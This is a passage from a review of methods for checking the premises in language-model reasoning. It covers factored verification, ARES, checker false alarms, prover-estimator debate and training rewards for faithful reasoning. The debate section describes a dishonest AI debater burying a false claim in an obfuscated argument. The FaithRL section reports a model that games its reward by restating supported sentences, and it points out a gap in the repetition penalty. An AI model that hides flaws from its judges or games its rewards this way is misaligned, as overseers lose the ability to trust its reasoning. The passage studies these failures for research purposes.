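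Real collections have large gaps. Giordano and Razniewski estimate that 20 web documents about a subject contain only 41% of the information in 200. Pavlíček and colleagues had an archive of web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. Of 99 claims, only 39 had archives containing every page the annotators had cited, and 33 had archives containing none of those pages. Med-TIV's collection may lack recent findings, regional guidelines and information on rare diseases.

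Sometimes, though, an empty search is the best available evidence against a claim. Giordano and Razniewski asked models for facts about 100 things that do not exist, such as the "Valdora Strait". GPT-5.4 produced 213 statements about 22 of them, and DeepSeek V3.2 produced 1,944 about 43. No page is likely to contradict a statement about the depth of an imaginary strait, so a checker that rejected only contradicted claims would accept it. An empty search gives the most reason for doubt when a true claim would appear on many pages. The population of Texas is on thousands of pages, while the number of employees at a small family firm may not be on any.

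### Conflicting and outdated sources

An authoritative source can be out of date by the time a model uses it. In August 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna confirmed that Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal and cited the company's own website, but Enrique Lores had taken over five months earlier. Walters and colleagues report that the model had run one search, received 18 results and opened none of them.

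Search results often contain both the old and the new answer. For athletes who had changed clubs, Walters and colleagues found the current club in the result snippets for 72% of the facts and the former club for 70%. Across all their tasks, models gave outdated answers 6.4% of the time when they read only snippets and 1.3% of the time when they opened a page and cited it. Some of that gap may reflect which questions the models opened pages for, so the team also tested putting the right page in the prompt. On 50 false claims about athletes' clubs, Gemma-4-31b endorsed 14 when it had to search and none when the page was in the prompt.

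Qwen3-8B, by contrast, endorsed 1 of the 50 outdated claims with no evidence, 8 of 49 with the right page in the prompt, and 16 of 49 when it had to search. Because every claim in this test was false, a model that tended to reject claims could score well without any relevant knowledge. Even so, search can evidently lead a model to endorse false claims it would otherwise reject.

Checkers handle disagreement between sources in different ways. Giordano and Razniewski's checker returns "neutral", the same verdict it gives when the sources do not settle the claim, while ReasonDiag reports an error. The checker that Pavlíček and colleagues tested has a separate "conflicting evidence" verdict, which is more informative but hard to get right. They note that in a recent AVeriTeC competition no system scored above 0.1 on claims with conflicting or insufficient evidence. None of these verdicts identifies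 which source is right. To do that, a checker needs to consider dates, original data and whether several pages copied a figure from one another.

### Premises that no document can settle

Documents can only partly support an estimate. If a chain of thought estimates how much water a school uses in a week, a checker can look up the typical use per pupil, but there may be no published total for that school. Similarly, a search cannot confirm a prediction that Texas will overtake California by 2050, only that someone has forecast it. Causal claims are harder to check because they can look like ordinary facts. Many articles might say that California's house prices cause people to move to Texas, but a checker that counts how many articles agree would confirm only that people believe this. To check the cause itself, it would need to find and judge the underlying studies.

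For premises about a private system, the source is the system itself. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a checker that can examine an AI agent's final response, the files it produced, the state of the system and the record of the agent's actions. The checker could use that record to verify an agent's claim that it ran the tests before changing the code, which no web page could confirm or refute.

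Checking other claims requires an experiment. *FactReview* (2026) checks claims in research papers by searching the literature and, where possible, running the papers' code. Removing the literature search reduced the share of known problems it found by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other check. On 28 papers with code, the rate at which it wrongly counted claims as supported rose from 6.5% to 8.0% when it could not run code.

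A well-supported premise can also be irrelevant. For example, Texas has a larger area than California, but that doesn't determine which state has more people. A checker that only looked up the premise would mark it as supported. SAFE might reject the step as off topic, and checking the inference should catch any conclusion about population drawn from area.

### The cost of checking a chain

The amount of computation depends mainly on how many premises a chain contains and how long the checker searches for each. The simplest version of the checker that Pavlíček and colleagues tested made about one model call per claim, while a version that planned its own searches made 4.3 to 7.2 and was no more accurate. *OpenFC* (2026), which describes a fact-checker trained to search the open web, reports an average of about nine tool calls per claim. At that rate, a chain with ten premises would need about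 90 tool calls.

SAFE checks whole chains and makes fewer than 15 model calls per question on average, including those that write the steps. Processing 3,000 questions took 144.2 million tokens, or about 48,000 per question, and the verifier accounted for 70% of them. Most of these tokens are repeated passages and earlier steps, which the system can store and reuse, so it had to process only about 5,300 new tokens per question. These figures exclude web searches because the passages came with the questions.

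The Med-TIV paper reports an eightfold reduction because its verifier reached 72.1% on MedQA with 4 chains per question, while Med-PRM needed 32 to reach 70.0%. That comparison counts only the chains the Qwen model wrote. Med-TIV also writes an analysis and may run several searches for each chain, so the overall reduction is probably smaller.

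## Checking claims one at a time

Factored verification splits a text into single claims, checks each one separately and combines the verdicts. A narrow question is easier to answer than a broad one, and a checker that looks at one claim at a time is less likely to accept it just because it fits the rest of the text. SAFE and ReasonDiag use a similar method with retrieved sources, while the earliest versions relied on the model's memory or on documents the user supplied. But the checker has many chances to make a mistake in a long chain of thought, and some errors can't be seen when the claims are checked separately.

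### Early results with summaries and biographies

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, set out to measure how often language models misreport academic papers. They worked at Elicit, the research assistant that Ought had been building. In their method, a language model splits a summary into claims, estimates the probability that the source supports each one, and then revises the summary to deal with its own objections. The score for a summary with *n* claims is a product:

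$$P_{\text{summary}} = P_1 \times P_2 \times \dots \times P_n$$

Multiplying gives the right answer only if the claims are true or false independently of one another, which George and Stuhlmüller assumed for simplicity.

They tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs faithful summaries with ones containing a subtle falsehood. ChatGPT classified 71.2% correctly when it checked each claim in a separate prompt, but 63.3% when it listed and checked all the claims in a single prompt. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking the claims separately rather than from listing them. GPT-4 gained much less, scoring 76.2% with separate checks and 75.5% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

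The team then had models summarise the abstracts of eight papers for each of 200 real searches. The method counted 1.26 unsupported claims in the average GPT-4 summary. When the researchers read about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts, they agreed every time it had called a claim supported, but only 66% of the time when it had called one unsupported. To allow for these false alarms, they reduced the estimate by a third, to 0.84 per summary, and estimated that revision brought it down to 0.46. The 0.46 is less certain, because the same automatic method counted the errors before and after revision, and the correction for false alarms may not hold for revised text. Splitting the summary into separate claims did seem to matter, though, because when GPT-4 looked for false claims in its whole summary and then revised it, the reported number rose from 1.55 to 2.13.

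Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, developed almost the same procedure at the same time for a model with no source to consult. The model writes a draft, writes questions to check its facts, answers those questions and revises the draft. In the paper's example, the model's draft lists Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York, but the model correctly answers "Chicago" when asked where she was born.

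The versions of the procedure differ in whether the model can see the draft while it answers the check questions. In the joint version, it can see the draft and may repeat its mistakes. In the factored version, it gets each question in a fresh prompt without the draft. A further version adds a separate step that compares each answer with the draft. The table shows the results when Llama 65B wrote short biographies.

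| Method | Facts per biography | Facts supported by Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 16.6 | 55.9% |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% |
| Factored with separate comparison | 12.3 | 71.4% |

Hiding the draft added about 3 percentage points, and the explicit comparison added almost 8. Multiplying the two columns shows that the average biography went from roughly 9.3 true facts and 7.3 false ones to 8.8 true and 3.5 false, so checking removed about half of the false facts and very few of the true ones.

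It lost more correct answers on questions that asked for lists of people. The best version raised the share of correct names from 17% to 36%, but the average number of correct names per question fell from 0.59 to 0.38. That version answered all the check questions in one prompt that left out the draft.

Dhuliawala and colleagues also found that the model answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly, although only 17% of the names in its lists were right. Open questions worked better than yes-or-no questions because the model tended to agree with whatever claim the question contained. "What is the population of Texas?" is therefore a better check on the false Texas figure than "Does Texas have 39.53 million people?"

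The models in both papers are long out of date, and newer work has changed the procedure. Some of it builds the checks into training. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) trains a model on records containing an initial answer, an independent answer to a check question, a second attempt at the original question and a judgement of whether the answers agree. A more capable model writes the check questions. The method covers only short factual questions with known answers. Other methods change which claims the checker can use as premises, or how finely it splits the text.

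### Using only the claims that have passed

Checking a step in a chain of thought requires some of the earlier steps as premises. If the checker treats all of them as true, it will approve false conclusions that follow from an earlier error. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) presents ARES, a method that judges each claim using only earlier claims that have passed. PARC does something similar by following the links between steps, but it labels each step right or wrong, whereas ARES also handles doubtful ones.

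ARES divides a chain into base claims, which the question or context supplies, and derived claims, which the model writes. An entailment model, usually a language model with a suitable prompt, rates from 0 to 1 how likely it is that a set of premises supports a claim. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Keep each base claim with a preset probability, which was 0.95 in the main experiments.
2. Have the entailment model rate the first derived claim, using only the base claims kept in step 1.
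3. Keep the derived claim with a probability equal to its rating, so that a claim rated 0.8 stays in four runs out of five.
4. Do the same for each later claim in turn, using only the claims kept so far.
5. Repeat the whole process *N* times and average the ratings for each claim.

The score for claim *k* is therefore

$$\hat{\tau}_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} E(\text{claims kept in run } i,\ C_k)$$

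where *E* is the entailment model's rating. A low score suggests that the claim is unsound.

Suppose a user enters the two population figures from the original Texas argument as base claims, each with a probability of 0.95. Step 3, which says that Texas is bigger, is rated 1 in runs that keep both figures and 0 in all others. Its score is therefore 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. Step 4 gets the same score, so ARES doesn't catch the false figure. If the user suspects the Texas figure and sets its probability at 0.10, the scores for both steps fall to about 0.10. ARES correctly carries doubt about a base claim through to later steps, but that doubt has to come from outside ARES. You and colleagues explicitly assume that some external process has already confirmed the base claims.

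Entering the figures as derived claims doesn't solve the problem. Nothing in the question supports either figure, so ARES should reject the correct one for California along with the false one for Texas.

ARES does much better when an error occurs partway through a chain. In an example from You and colleagues, a chain applies artificial rules, such as "from H3, derive AZ". One step derives SG using a rule that does not exist, and the next derives C6 from SG using a genuine rule. A checker that accepts all the earlier steps gives the second step a score of 1.00. ARES has dropped SG by then, so it scores the step 0.00.

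The table shows results on four datasets with GPT-4o-mini as the entailment model. Each score is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps.

| Dataset | Material | ARES | All earlier claims accepted | One judgement of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | Mathematics with inserted errors | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 |
| DeltaBench | Long model-written reasoning | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 |
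| ClaimTrees | Artificial rules, with one missing | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | Recipes with a missing ingredient | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 |

ARES's large advantage over the method that accepts all earlier claims is limited to ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, which You and colleagues built to contain propagated errors. They note that the other two datasets contain fewer such errors and don't always label them. ARES also depends heavily on its entailment model. With Qwen3-4B as that model, it scored 63.6 on PRMBench, below the 67.5 for judging the whole chain at once.

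The paper also offers a statistical guarantee. For a chain with *m* derived claims, every score will be within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of runs satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With ten derived claims and both ε and δ set to 0.1, this comes to 265 runs. ARES saves work by reusing ratings when the same premises and claim come up again.

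The "true value" here is the average rating that the same entailment model would give over infinitely many runs. The guarantee holds for any entailment model, even one that rates every claim 1 regardless of what the chain contains. It limits the error from using a finite number of runs, but not errors in the entailment model or the base claims.

### The arithmetic of many premises

Suppose a chain depends on 20 independent premises, each with a 97% chance of being true. All 20 are true in about 54% of such chains (0.97²⁰). Suppose also that a checker rejects 70% of false premises and 5% of true ones, and that a chain passes only if the checker accepts every premise.

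Let *n* be the number of premises, *t* the chance that each is true, *c* the share of false premises the checker catches and *f* the share of true premises it rejects. The chance that a chain passes is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \left[\,t(1-f) + (1-t)(1-c)\,\right]^n = (0.9215 + 0.0090)^{20} \approx 0.24$$

The chance that a passing chain has no false premise is

$$P(\text{all true} \mid \text{pass}) = \left[\frac{t(1-f)}{t(1-f) + (1-t)(1-c)}\right]^n \approx 0.82$$

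Finally, the chance that the checker rejects a chain whose premises are all true is

$$P(\text{reject} \mid \text{all true}) = 1 - (1-f)^n = 1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

When the checker accepts a chain, the chance that its premises are all true rises from 54% to 82%. But the checker also rejects almost two thirds of the chains that have nothing wrong with them.

The checker wrongly rejects only one in 20 true premises, but about seven in ten of its rejections are false alarms because true premises outnumber false ones by about 32 to 1. An average chain has 19.4 true premises, of which the checker rejects 0.97, and 0.6 false ones, of which it rejects 0.42.

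The table shows how the results change with a better checker, or with two checks that must both object before a premise fails.

| Checker | Chains that pass | Passing chains with no false premise | Fully true chains rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 54% | 0% |
| Catches 70%, rejects 5% of true premises | 24% | 82% | 64% |
| Catches 90%, rejects 5% of true premises | 21% | 94% | 64% |
| Catches 70%, rejects 1% of true premises | 54% | 83% | 18% |
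| Two independent 70%/5% checks, both must object | 71% | 73% | 5% |

Catching more false premises makes the chains that pass more reliable, but the checker still rejects just as many true chains. Reducing false alarms saves many of those true chains, with little effect on the reliability of the chains that pass.

The damage from a false alarm also depends on how much the rest of the text relies on the removed claim. A summary or biography can usually lose a sentence without much harm, which may be why Dhuliawala and colleagues could remove so many false facts with little loss. Removing a true premise from a chain of reasoning can do more harm, because later steps may need it.

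An unreliable checker is better used to choose which premises to verify with a search or send to a person. In this example, it would flag about 1.4 of the 20 premises in an average chain. If this second check were always right and corrected every false premise it was given, 83% of chains would end up with no false premises, and no true chain would be lost. The other 17% would still contain false premises that the checker hadn't flagged.

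### When the checker makes the same mistake

These figures assume independence, and some departures from it help. Suppose half of all chains cover familiar topics and contain no false premises, while each premise in the other half has a 94% chance of being true. Overall, 97% of premises are still true, but about 65% of chains have no false premise, up from 54%. False alarms also reject fewer true chains when they cluster in a few chains.

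A checker is dangerous when it shares the writer's false beliefs. If it therefore catches only 10% of false premises, and rejects 5% of true ones, 56% of the chains it passes have no false premise, barely more than the 54% without checking. It also rejects 64% of the fully true chains. A catch rate measured on another model's errors could therefore be badly misleading when a model checks itself.

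A model that answers check questions without seeing its draft can't copy from the draft, but the draft and the new answers still come from the same memory. Asking a question several times and taking the most common answer has the same limitation, because it fails when most attempts give the same wrong answer.

*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) found that reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. The main comparison used two Qwen3 models, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, that can answer with or without writing out their reasoning, so only the reasoning varied and the model stayed the same. Each model answered 1,171 mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems eight times in each mode.

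Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem coincide. If *n* answers are wrong and *n* with subscript *a* of them give the particular answer *a*, the measure is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose a model gives five wrong figures for the population of Texas. If all five differ, *C* is 0. If four of them are 39.53 million and the fifth is something else, *C* is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 0.6.

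Reasoning raised the average in all ten combinations of model and benchmark. On one set of mathematics problems, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the larger one. The two modes get different problems wrong, which could have distorted the comparison. Althoubi therefore repeated it using only problems that both modes had answered wrongly at least twice. Reasoning still raised the average in all nine combinations with enough problems to compare.

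More concentrated errors did not make voting less useful overall. Reasoning also made the models right more often, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the attempts were correct fell from 37% to 14%. On the same mathematics problems, voting achieved about a quarter of the possible improvement whether or not the models reasoned. Agreement between attempts also still helped distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. On the other benchmarks, a correct answer from the smaller model had more agreement than a wrong one about 81% of the time with reasoning and 87% without.

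However, the errors that survive such a vote are harder to find. Althoubi tried giving more weight to answers the model seemed more confident in, but none of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark did significantly better than a simple vote.

These results concern final answers to exam problems, and nobody has repeated the experiment with single recalled premises. Premises may behave differently, since recalling a population takes less reasoning than solving an equation. Still, the results give good reason not to treat repeated checks by one model as independent. The table's row for two independent checks is therefore a best case, and so is any estimate that multiplies the chances of separate checks failing. Running ARES more times doesn't add independent checks either, because every run uses the same entailment model.

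### What is lost in splitting

Some errors lie in the connection between claims. For example, a model could split "California has more people than Texas because it has a longer coastline" into the claims that California has more people and that it has a longer coastline. Both are true, but the split leaves out "because", the doubtful part of the sentence.

George and Stuhlmüller found errors of this kind in summaries of papers. Some summaries implied a link between two unrelated findings, and others presented the purpose of a study as its result. A checker can catch such errors only if the claim it receives still contains the connection. ARES has the opposite limitation. It takes the division into claims as given and can't locate an error inside a single claim.

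Splitting can also create false alarms. An argument might begin "Suppose Texas had 39.53 million people" to work out how many seats it would have in Congress. If splitting drops the word "suppose", the checker is left with a false statement about the present and rejects a sound argument. The same problem arises with proofs by contradiction, which assume something false in order to refute it.

Checking claims one at a time can also miss a hidden premise, such as the assumption that both population figures refer to roughly the same date. Figures from 2021 and 1980 could each be right for their year and pass separately, and only a check that compares the two dates would find the mismatch.

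How finely to split a text depends on the text itself. *Graph of Verification* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares two settings. The first uses generated triangles of numbers in which each number is the sum of two numbers in the row above. A triangle that starts with eight numbers contains 28 additions. Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 49.5 when it checked the whole triangle at once, and 98.1 when it checked each addition separately and saw only the two numbers involved.

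With a score that high, the model can have rejected at most about 4% of the correct triangles, or roughly one mistaken objection per 700 additions if the mistakes are independent. The checker in the example of 20 premises made one for every 20 premises. Checking claims one at a time works well over a long chain when each check is as reliable as addition, but few checks of recalled facts are that reliable.

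For mathematical solutions written in ordinary prose, Fang and colleagues checked whole paragraphs and let the model see every earlier paragraph that had passed. The table gives F1 scores for Qwen2.5-32B on two parts of ProcessBench. PARC checks each step separately against only the premises it needs.

| Problems | Whole solution at once | PARC | Paragraphs with earlier text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 59.8 | 70.0 | 78.1 |
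| Competition mathematics | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |

This suggests that larger pieces are safer when a model can't reliably tell which premises a step needs. But the comparison changes both the size of the pieces and the amount of context, so it doesn't show which one helped. The figures for PARC come from its own authors' replies to reviewers, because their code was not available. Paragraph checks also increased false alarms. On olympiad problems, the share of correct solutions that the same model accepted fell from 90.0% to 79.9%.

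Another option is to judge all the steps together. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* describes a search for the combination of true and false labels that best fits both the steps and the final answer. These labels then serve as training data for a model that can judge new chains directly. This avoids treating claims as independent, but the final answer may do little to reveal a false premise that leaves it correct, as in the Florida version of the Texas argument.

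### A flaw that nobody can locate

Even a perfect split into separate claims fails if no one can tell which claim is false. Researchers studying AI debate ran into this problem in 2020, in experiments with people. In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge who could not settle the question alone. One debater breaks its answer into smaller claims, and the other picks one to dispute. The first then breaks that claim down further, until the dispute is small enough for the judge to decide. The researchers hoped that a dishonest debater would always have to defend a false claim eventually.

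*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about prime numbers to show what goes wrong. A dishonest debater claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can prove that the number has factors without finding them, and finding them may be infeasible for any computer. The debater divides the possible factors into, say, ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor.

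If the ranges go up to the square root of the number, exactly one of the ten claims is false. The honest debater knows that a false claim exists but has no better than a one-in-ten chance of choosing it. The dishonest debater then splits the chosen range into ten smaller ones, and after six rounds the chance of choosing the false claim every time falls to one in a million. This is an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is hidden among many plausible claims.

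Factored verification has the same weakness. A checker that examined the ten claims separately could reasonably give each a 90% chance of being true, so none would look suspicious. Multiplying those probabilities as if the claims were independent gives a 35% chance that all ten are true, but the real chance is zero, because the quick test has already shown that one of them must be false. A user could face the same puzzle with a long chain of thought if good evidence contradicted its conclusion but every premise looked sound.

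In prover-estimator debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. A prover breaks the answer into claims, and an estimator assigns a probability to each claim and each combination of claims. The prover then chooses a claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate repeats on that claim, and a human judges the final one. The prover's chance of earning a small reward at the start rises with the probability the estimator gives its answer. After that, the prover earns rewards only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

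In the prime-number example, the estimator can assume that exactly one of the ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each claim then has a 90% chance of being true, but the chance that all ten are true is zero. The dishonest prover can't locate the factor either, so it can't predict whether 90% is too high or too low for any given range. On average, it gains nothing from hiding the flaw. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a suitable estimator exists in general and needs only moderately more computation than the prover, provided that each claim splits into a small number of parts.

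The price is that an honest prover is guaranteed a useful reward only if its argument does not depend too delicately on single claims. The paper measures this with a number ρ. If each claim in an argument differs from the truth with probability at most ε, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most

$$\rho \times \varepsilon$$

Suppose two thirds of studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion is that most studies find this. Overturning that conclusion means reversing a quarter of the favourable studies. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a one-in-four chance of changing and the conclusion always changes, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all 20 of its premises and someone makes one of them false at random, each premise has a one-in-20 chance of changing and the conclusion always fails, so ρ is 20.

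The guaranteed reward for an honest prover shrinks quickly as ρ grows. With *d* levels of splitting, it is

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{\,d+1}}$$

With one level, that comes to 1/16 for the drug example and 1/400 for the argument with 20 premises. When every premise is essential, the protocol has little or no advantage over disputing randomly chosen claims. Many chains of thought have this structure, including the original Texas argument, in which one wrong digit ruins the conclusion.

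If the only arguments available are too delicate, the protocol rejects them even when they are true, because it can't distinguish them from obfuscated ones. This protects against dishonest provers but causes more false alarms, much as strict checking did with 20 premises.

The result is a theorem, and the paper leaves tests with language models to later work. The current version, dated July 2026, corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem by changing the definition of ρ. The proof covers average performance over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could use machine-checked proofs in Lean for mathematical claims and debate for conclusions that draw on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

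## Rewarding true premises in training

Checking finished reasoning doesn't change the model that wrote it, but using the checker's verdicts as rewards in training may teach the model to write fewer false premises. Rewarding only right answers doesn't reliably teach this, because a false premise can lead to a right answer.

Many developers train reasoning models with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares the rewards for several attempts at the same question. If attempt *i* gets a reward *R*, its advantage is

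$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes every word of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model makes four attempts at the question of whether Texas or Florida has more people:

| Attempt | Texas | Florida | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.53m (true) | 21.78m (true) | Texas | 1 | +1 |
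| 2 | 39.53m (false) | 21.78m (true) | Texas | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 29.53m (true) | 31.78m (false) | Florida | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 19.53m (false) | 21.78m (true) | Florida | 0 | −1 |

Training encourages the false Texas figure of 39.53 million in attempt 2 as strongly as the true figure of 29.53 million in attempt 1. It also discourages the true figure in attempt 3, because the false figure for Florida makes that answer wrong. Over the four attempts, the net effect is to encourage the false Texas figure but not the true one.

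A false premise that does no harm on one question can cause an error on another. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected cases in which a small model answered a question about a news article correctly although its reasoning misreported the article. For each case, GPT-5.2 wrote five new questions designed to trigger the same mistake, and the team kept the one that caused the most errors. On these questions, two models gave answers unsupported by the article 59% and 49% of the time. Because of this selection, the rates show that the harm is possible but don't measure how common it is.

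### Whether reasoning training adds false claims

The best-known evidence that reasoning training makes models less factual is *The Hallucination Dilemma* (Li and Ng, 2025). It compared six ordinary models with counterparts trained for reasoning on three tests of false claims. The reasoning models did worse. On TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, DeepSeek-V3 answered 53.0% of the questions truthfully, while its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1, answered 45.2% truthfully.

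But the models in a pair can differ in much more than reasoning training, and four of the six reasoning models were trained on DeepSeek-R1's worked examples, not with reinforcement learning. Li and Ng's results also include a counterexample, in which OpenAI's o1 beat GPT-4o on all three tests, scoring 62.4% against 59.0% on TruthfulQA.

Li and Ng also give theoretical reasons for concern. If a model has a 1% chance of answering correctly, the random variation in its training signal is about ten times as large as the signal. A model that always gives the same wrong answer gets a reward of 0 every time, so the reward doesn't push it to change. These arguments better explain why false claims survive training than why training would add them.

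Training one model in different ways is a fairer test. In *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, rewarding only the answer. Each model improved on all three of the team's tests of factual accuracy. Llama 3 8B's score on TruthfulQA, for instance, rose from 35.5% to 40.3%.

Those tests evaluate final answers, and a model's reasoning can get worse while its answers get better. When Nie and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with the same kind of reward, its answers agreed with the supplied articles more often as training went on, but its reasoning agreed with them less often. Their training may have gone badly, however, because the model's accuracy, measured by word overlap with the reference answers, fell from 44.9% to 38.7% even though they rewarded only right answers.

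A reward for right answers also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. In *TruthRL* (2025), a model trained with such a reward quickly stopped abstaining on nearly all questions. The model then guesses instead, and some of the guesses are false. Reinforcement learning had no consistent effect on the Knowledge Index, which fell for one model and rose slightly for another. Whether reasoning training adds false claims therefore seems to depend on the reward, and on whether one counts wrong answers, false steps or guesses.

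### Scoring each sentence against a source

Li and Ng's remedy is to reward the sentences of the reasoning as well as the answer. A small fact-checking model called HHEM-2.1 compares each sentence with passages from Wikipedia. A sentence scores 1 if the passages support it, −1 if they contradict it and 0 otherwise. For an attempt with *N* sentences, the total reward is

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} r_j$$

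Each sentence then gets its own advantage. Contradicted sentences in an attempt that did well overall get the attempt's advantage with the sign reversed, as do supported sentences in an attempt that did badly.

Suppose each attempt at the Florida question has three sentences, one for each population and one comparing them, and the passages give both true figures. Attempt 2 gets a reward of 1 + ⅓ and has an advantage of 0.65, so its false figure gets −0.65. Attempt 3 gets a reward of −⅓ and has an advantage of −0.97, so its true figure for Texas gets +0.97. Training now makes the false figure less likely and the true one more likely.

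This method raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on TruthfulQA from 38.2% without further training to 58.4%. Hu and colleagues reran it and compared it with GRPO using answer rewards and with their own method, which needs no source. Their method gives a step more credit if it agrees with the model's other attempts at the same question, especially those that ended in a right answer. The table shows average scores across three tests of factual accuracy.

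| Model | Untrained | Answer reward only | Li and Ng | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 25.2 | 26.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 42.4 | 47.4 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 38.9 | 44.6 | 45.1 | 46.2 |

For the two Instruct models, most of the improvement came from rewarding answers. Scoring sentences against a source changed the average by −0.3 to +1.2 points.

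Rewarding agreement between attempts makes sense if models mostly misstate facts they know. Hu and colleagues had a larger model find the false step in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's failed solutions and turn it into a separate question. The smaller model answered that question correctly in 68% of the failures. A random slip would usually disappear on a second try too, so this doesn't prove that the surrounding reasoning caused the errors. After training, such errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9% of all solutions. If the model repeats a false belief in every attempt, the method would reward that belief rather than correct it.

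### FaithRL and the problem of useless truths

FaithRL, Nie and colleagues' training method, also uses HHEM-2.1, but it scores each sentence of the reasoning 1 if the supplied text supports it and −1 otherwise, provided the final answer is right. If the answer is wrong, every sentence gets −1, so FaithRL would discourage the true Texas figure in attempt 3, whereas Li and Ng's method encourages it.

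FaithRL also cuts some attempts off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model continue again from just before it. Training can then compare two continuations of the same supported beginning.

During training, the model learned to score well without reasoning better. When asked whether the director of *Wild City* or the director of *Codine* was born earlier, it stated who directed each film, then repeated this in different words, adding that it "aligns with" the information provided. The text contained both birth dates, 1921 and 1955, but the model ended its reasoning without comparing them.

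Nie and colleagues therefore added a penalty for sentences that provide no new information. For each sentence *j*, a program finds the most similar earlier sentence, called the anchor. If the similarity is above 0.9, the program counts how many sentences so far, including *j*, have restated that anchor. With that count as *L*, and leaving aside a separate penalty for repeated phrases, a supported sentence earns

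$$r_j = \max(0,\ 1 - 0.2\,L_j)$$

The first restatement earns 0.8, the second 0.6 and the fifth nothing. But if each restatement resembles the previous one more than it resembles the original, the anchor changes each time, so *L* stays at 1 and the model keeps earning 0.8 for every restatement.

In tests of the DeepSeek model on five question sets, adding the penalty raised the share of answers supported by the text from 77.9% to 79.8% and accuracy from 61.1% to 62.3%. These gains are modest, and neither score measures how many useless sentences remained. The next table shows results for the complete method, with the share of supported answers first and accuracy second.

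| Model | Untrained | Answer reward only | Li and Ng | FaithRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 66.2 / 44.9 | 77.3 / 38.7 | 69.5 / 54.2 | 79.8 / 62.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 / 60.2 | 80.0 / 63.7 | 81.7 / 61.5 | 83.5 / 65.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 / 69.3 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 90.2 / 69.5 | 91.5 / 73.7 |

Much of the improvement seems to come from the second continuations. Without them, the DeepSeek model's share of supported answers fell to 67.2%, barely above the untrained model's 66.2%, although accuracy was still 54.3%.

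Like SAFE, FaithRL treats the supplied text as true, so a sentence repeating an article's false population figure would earn 1 and a sentence giving the true figure would earn −1. This suits a model that summarises a company's documents, because its users want to know what the documents contain. For premises the model recalls from memory, the reward is only as accurate as the supplied text.

### Scoring how a model uses evidence

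Another option is to reward how a model looks for and weighs evidence. In *FaithMed*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) do this for medical questions, using five parts of evidence-based medicine: asking a clear question, acquiring evidence, appraising it, applying it to the patient and assessing the decision. They cut an initial 26 yes-or-no criteria to 15 by merging or dropping those that overlapped or rarely varied.

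In training, the model can search medical texts as it reasons. A language model judges each step by the relevant criteria, so a search gets credit for acquiring evidence and a step that follows a search gets credit for appraising and applying the results. The advantage of a step combines the reward for the final answer with this process score:

$$A_{\text{step}} = A_{\text{answer}} + 0.05\,A_{\text{process}}$$

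One question asks which metal has built up in the body of a patient with movement problems, psychiatric symptoms and rings around the corneas. A model with search but without this training found a list of diseases that resemble Wilson disease and wrongly answered lead. The trained model picked out a passage stating that copper causes the rings in Wilson disease, and gave less weight to the list.

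| Model | Search, no training | Search, answer reward only | FaithMed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 38.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.5% | 56.5% | 61.2% |

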